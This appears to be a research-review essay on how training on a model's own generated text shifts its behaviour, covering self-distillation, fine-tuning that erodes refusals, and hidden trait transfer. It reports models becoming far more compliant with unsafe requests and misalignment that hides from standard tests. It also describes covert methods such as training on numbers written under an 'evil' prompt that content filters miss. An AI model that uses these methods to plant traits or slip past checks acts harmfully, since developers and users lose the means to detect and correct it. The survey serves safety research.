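$$w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, s)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The responses that remain then follow $p(y \mid x, s)$, because $p(y \mid x)\,w(y)$ equals it. A filter that favours certain responses can therefore push a model in the same direction as an instruction that the model never received. However, the filter can only select from responses that the model produces. If a model refuses a request once in 100 attempts, finding one refusal takes about 100 samples.

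New behaviour can also consist mostly of likely words. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1 percent and each of the next 99 tokens 80 percent. The refusal has a perplexity of 1.31, compared with 1.25 if the first token were also at 80 percent. The model rarely refuses, but the text of the refusal is almost as predictable as its usual answers. The safety data that Qwen3 1.7B wrote for itself had an average perplexity of 1.55 under that model, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety answers from a larger model.

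Developers have used this approach since at least 2021, when Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave as if its prompt still contained a description of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. Meta later used the same technique in the safety training of Llama 2. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against written principles and revises them. Developers then train the original model on the revised answers and apply reinforcement learning with feedback from a model. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a reasoning model receives the relevant safety policy in its prompt and writes reasoning that refers to it. Developers filter this text, train the model on it without the policy in the prompt, and then apply reinforcement learning.

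In both methods, the model writes the training text, guided by written principles. The methods show that a model's own text can change its behaviour, but not whether another model's text, written under the same principles, would work as well.

### The same behaviour from two authors

In a small test by Lee and colleagues, text from Qwen3 1.7B was more effective at teaching DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B to refuse than the DeepSeek model's own text. They had each model write safety data with the same refusal instruction, then trained each on the other's data. The DeepSeek model's harmfulness score fell by 14.3 points after training on Qwen's text, but by only 8.0 points, from 50.2 to 42.2, after training on its own.

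Training on the other model's text also hurt reasoning more. Both students lost accuracy, and Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point after training on its own text. But the swap doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because Qwen was safer and better at reasoning than the DeepSeek model before training. Qwen's answers may have been better, which would help explain both the DeepSeek model's larger gain in safety and Qwen's large loss in reasoning.

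A wider comparison of training methods also had mixed results. Self-written safety data produced the lowest harmfulness score in six of seven models, although the methods differed in more than who wrote the text. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, whose score fell from 39.1 to 19.1 with its own text and to 13.6 with the 1,000 STAR-1 answers. The STAR-1 answers lowered its reasoning accuracy by 3.2 points, while its own text lowered it by 0.1. On Qwen3 8B, three of the methods that used a larger model's answers led to slightly better reasoning than self-written data did, so text from another author doesn't always harm reasoning more.

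Sampling text from the current model during training, instead of using a fixed set of its answers, made little difference to safety. With Qwen3 0.6B, a fixed set of self-written answers lowered the harmfulness score from 48.2 to 29.7. On-policy self-distillation, with the refusal instruction in the teacher's prompt, lowered it to 28.9. The on-policy method preserved reasoning slightly better but took about twelve times as long.

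All of these comparisons concern refusals, so they don't show whether a model's own text is more or less effective than another author's at teaching harmful behaviour.

### A harmless cue that weakens refusals

A model's own text can nevertheless produce large, unintended changes. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two models that gave safe answers to 20 harmful prompts. They trained each model to match the probabilities it would produce with a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", added to the prompt. After each update, the changed model became the next teacher.

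The table shows how often the models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which appeared in training. The cue was "Excellent" in every trained condition.

| Training condition | Phi-4 14B (%) | Qwen3 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 31 |
| Harmful prompts, answers written with the cue | 94 | 97 |
| Selected harmless prompts, answers written with the cue | 70 | 83 |
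| Selected harmless prompts, answers written without the cue | 70 | 53 |

The change spread far beyond the 20 training prompts. Scores on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact, which supports the second premise. However, any test of refusals would have revealed the problem. Larger models changed more. Qwen3 32B's compliance rose by 64 percentage points when the cue was "Excellent".

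Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals and not to pressure the model. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent. An explicit cue against helping, "Do not help with my request", did not increase compliance.

They suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens and that repeated training amplifies the shift. If each round multiplied the odds of a compliant opening by 1.1, a probability of 1 percent would rise to only 1.1 percent after one round but to about 54 percent after 50. This explanation fits their finding that the trained models diverged from the original mainly at the start of their answers. But it is incomplete, because the two harmless cues lowered compliance or left it unchanged when the original model merely read them.

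The same words can have one effect when a model reads them in a prompt and the opposite effect when they shape the targets of repeated training. Results about training on a model's own text are therefore no evidence about how a model reacts when it only reads such text, for example in a long conversation with another copy of itself.

There are also reasons not to expect this failure in every self-distillation run. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause it. The researchers found harmless prompts that did by calculating which updates would move the model towards the answers of a version they had already misaligned. For each run they reported the epoch with the highest combined score for harmful behaviour, and the model produced nonsense when trained for too long. They did not repeat the procedure with another model's text, so the experiment shows that a model's own text can be an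 effective way to change its behaviour, but not that it is unusually effective.

### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Research on how fine-tuning can accidentally make models less safe goes back to a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful responses afterwards. Luxi He and colleagues later found that harmless examples in list, bullet-point or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most.

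Fraser and colleagues tested whether the answers or the process of fine-tuning caused the loss of safety. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 14,624 questions from each collection, using either the original answers or the model's own. Training on its own answers led to far less compliance with harmful requests than training on the original ones, so the fine-tuning process was not the main cause. After one pass through its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, but further passes left it slightly less safe than it had been.

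Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers in both collections as human-written, but OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 wrote the ones in Alpaca. The damage therefore came from unfamiliar answers in general, not only from human ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar result with rephrasing. Llama 2 responded safely to 82 percent of harmful requests after training on Dolly's original answers, and to 96 percent after training on rephrased ones.

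Random variation in these results is large. With the same data and settings, Fraser and colleagues obtained compliance rates between 73 and 82 percent for the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, depending on the random seed and sampling. The gap between self-written and original answers was consistent across both collections, but smaller differences between single runs may be due to chance.

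Fine-tuning a model on its own ordinary answers leaves its refusals mostly intact because it changes the model little. This supports both the second premise and the main objection. Self-written answers become a way to change behaviour only when a prompt, a filter or repeated training pushes them in a particular direction.

Text the model didn't write can also change its behaviour without obvious damage elsewhere. The attack with 100 malicious examples left the model's other capabilities intact. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models that were trained on insecure code presented as material for a programming course. They appeared aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. The training text was off-policy, so this kind of concealment doesn't depend on a model's own text. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context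 Confusion* (2026) reports that even well-behaved training answers can cause misalignment if the model applies what it learned in one context to another. The effect doesn't spread widely, so a general test can easily miss it.

### Answers written under a harmful system prompt

Suppose a developer collects a model's answers under a system prompt that tells it to be evil, then trains the same model on those answers without the prompt. If the answers are openly harmful, at least some of their words are unlikely without the prompt, even though the model wrote them. Training on such answers should change the model quickly, but a content filter should catch most of them.

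Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, studied a version that such a filter would miss, in which the model with the evil prompt wrote only numbers. Students trained on these numbers then answered 300 test prompts, and the table gives the share of their answers that were unsafe.

| Training data | Unsafe according to language models (%) | Unsafe according to people (%) |
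|---|---|---|
| Numbers written without the evil prompt | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 examples written with it | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| 20,000 examples written with it | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| 40,000 examples written with it | 33.7 | 38.0 |

The change per example is small. Forty thousand examples raised the share of unsafe responses by about 32 percentage points, or less than one point per 1,000 examples, whereas 100 openly malicious answers had removed another model's safeguards. The effect is broad, though, since training on numbers affected advice on making money and opinions on ruling the world. It is also difficult to detect in either the training data or the trained model. The numbers contain nothing harmful, and the students were about as likely as before to begin their responses to harmful requests with a refusal, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed the change.

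The number of different examples mattered more than the amount of training. In a separate experiment on animal and plant preferences, Dong and colleagues kept the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were unique. Transfer was stronger with more unique rows. Simple averaging would explain this. If every example has a small lean $\delta$ in the same direction and random variation $\sigma$, the lean of $n$ independent examples adds up to $n\delta$, but their random variation adds up to only about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of lean to variation grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples make the lean twice as clear. Repeating examples does not improve this ratio. A check of a small pilot dataset can therefore miss a trait that emerges at full scale.

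The student can also acquire the teacher's misalignment by training on text the student wrote itself. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment passed to students more strongly through on-policy distillation than through SFT on the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, but the teacher's probabilities determine how training changes the student's behaviour.

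### Human text of equal perplexity

If a person's answers are as predictable to a model as its own, training on them should do little more damage to its other abilities than training on its own. Masking the unlikely tokens in human answers had that effect. But texts with equal perplexity can still change the model's behaviour differently, because they can push its weights in different directions.

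There is no reason to expect an ordinary collection of human answers to lean towards the evil prompt in the previous example, but a selected collection might. A developer can calculate the weight $w(y)$ for any text, and so could pick the human answers that the evil prompt would make more likely. Logit-linear selection already applies a similar principle to answers from Stack Exchange. The selected human text can then push the model in the same direction. The advantage of the model's own text in this case is that a prompted model can write it on demand, whereas finding enough suitable human text requires a large collection.

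Model-written text may also spread bad behaviour more widely than human text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on model-written bad advice in one subject made models misaligned in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Natural human data had the same broad effect only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The comparison didn't hold perplexity equal, and the two kinds of data may also have differed in content.

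### Another author's text in the model's own words

With paraphrasing, one model can supply the content of a text and another the wording. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased them, either with no system prompt or with one telling the model that it loved a certain animal. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

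The copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often after training on paraphrases by the dolphin-loving version than after training on neutral ones. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. A second judge rejected only about 2 percent of the paraphrases it checked, so most of the effect probably came from wording choices that preserved the meaning.

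The preference transferred even through sentences hostile to dolphins. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased sentences such as one calling a dolphin's appearance displeasing, the trained copy's preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher than the control's. Neutral paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect on the preference. Blank and colleagues found that a single steering vector accounted for the transfer of a preference for tigers through paraphrases.

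The wording therefore mattered more than the source of the content in passing on a trait. Another author's text can pass on a trait after the model paraphrases it, but only if the model has that trait or is instructed to add it. A neutral paraphrase can help preserve existing behaviour, as the Dolly results show. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model and animal preferences, and no person checked that the paraphrases were faithful.

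### Copies, logs and transcripts

The third premise is exactly true of two copies with the same weights, prompt and sampling settings. They have the same output distribution, so it makes no difference which of them wrote a response. Chen and colleagues suggest that on-policy data is safer to learn from than the experience of other agents. If the other agent is an identical copy facing the same prompts, its experience is on-policy too, at least until the first update.

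Deployed copies of a model rarely meet these conditions. They work with different system prompts and documents, and if a training set omits that context, its text still contains any tendency the prompt introduced, as with the evil prompt. Agent transcripts also contain user messages and tool output, which the model didn't write. Versions from different stages of training differ even more, although a model can learn more from a later version's answers than from its own.

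Text from an unrelated model doesn't guarantee safety either, although it transmits traits more weakly than text from a copy. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was GPT, Claude or another model, then trained a Gemma model on its text with every name removed. With enough examples, the Gemma model ranked the assigned identity above the alternatives in all five cases. Animal and plant preferences also passed between model families, but more weakly than within them.

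For the fourth premise, the direction of current practice is clearer than its scale. Dong and colleagues describe model-written data as a standard part of training after the initial stage, including reasoning and agent transcripts that large models produce for smaller ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from users' reactions to its answers. Neither paper establishes how much of a typical training set comes from the model being trained.

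A large amount of the model's own text also isn't enough by itself to change its behaviour. Ordinary logs have no average effect if the prompts stay attached and nobody filters the responses. If the developer removes the prompts, the effects of users' many different instructions may partly cancel out, while those of an instruction that appears in most conversations would add up. Dong and colleagues found a simple form of this competition when they gave a teacher two preferences at once. The preference that came first in the prompt was easier to detect in the student, and the other emerged only with more data. If users or automatic graders favour a certain kind of response, keeping the responses they prefer also pushes the next model towards it.

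### Persistence under later training

Later training can remove unwanted behaviour quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a less complete recovery in a vision-language model. In one example, the misalignment score of its answer fell from 95 to 55 after harmless fine-tuning. Whether a behaviour seems to persist can also depend on the test, because a behaviour that no longer appears in response to ordinary prompts may return in a context that resembles the original training.

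None of these experiments compares a behaviour instilled with a model's own text to the same behaviour instilled with another author's text. Such a comparison would need two models, one trained each way, that show the behaviour equally often and then receive the same later training.

The mathematics predicts that further training on a model's own unfiltered samples will not, on average, remove a behaviour the model has acquired, because those samples contain the behaviour at its new rate. On-policy training on an unrelated task usually preserves a model's existing abilities, so it may also preserve unwanted behaviour. If so, the behaviour would persist because of the text used in later training, regardless of what text first taught it.
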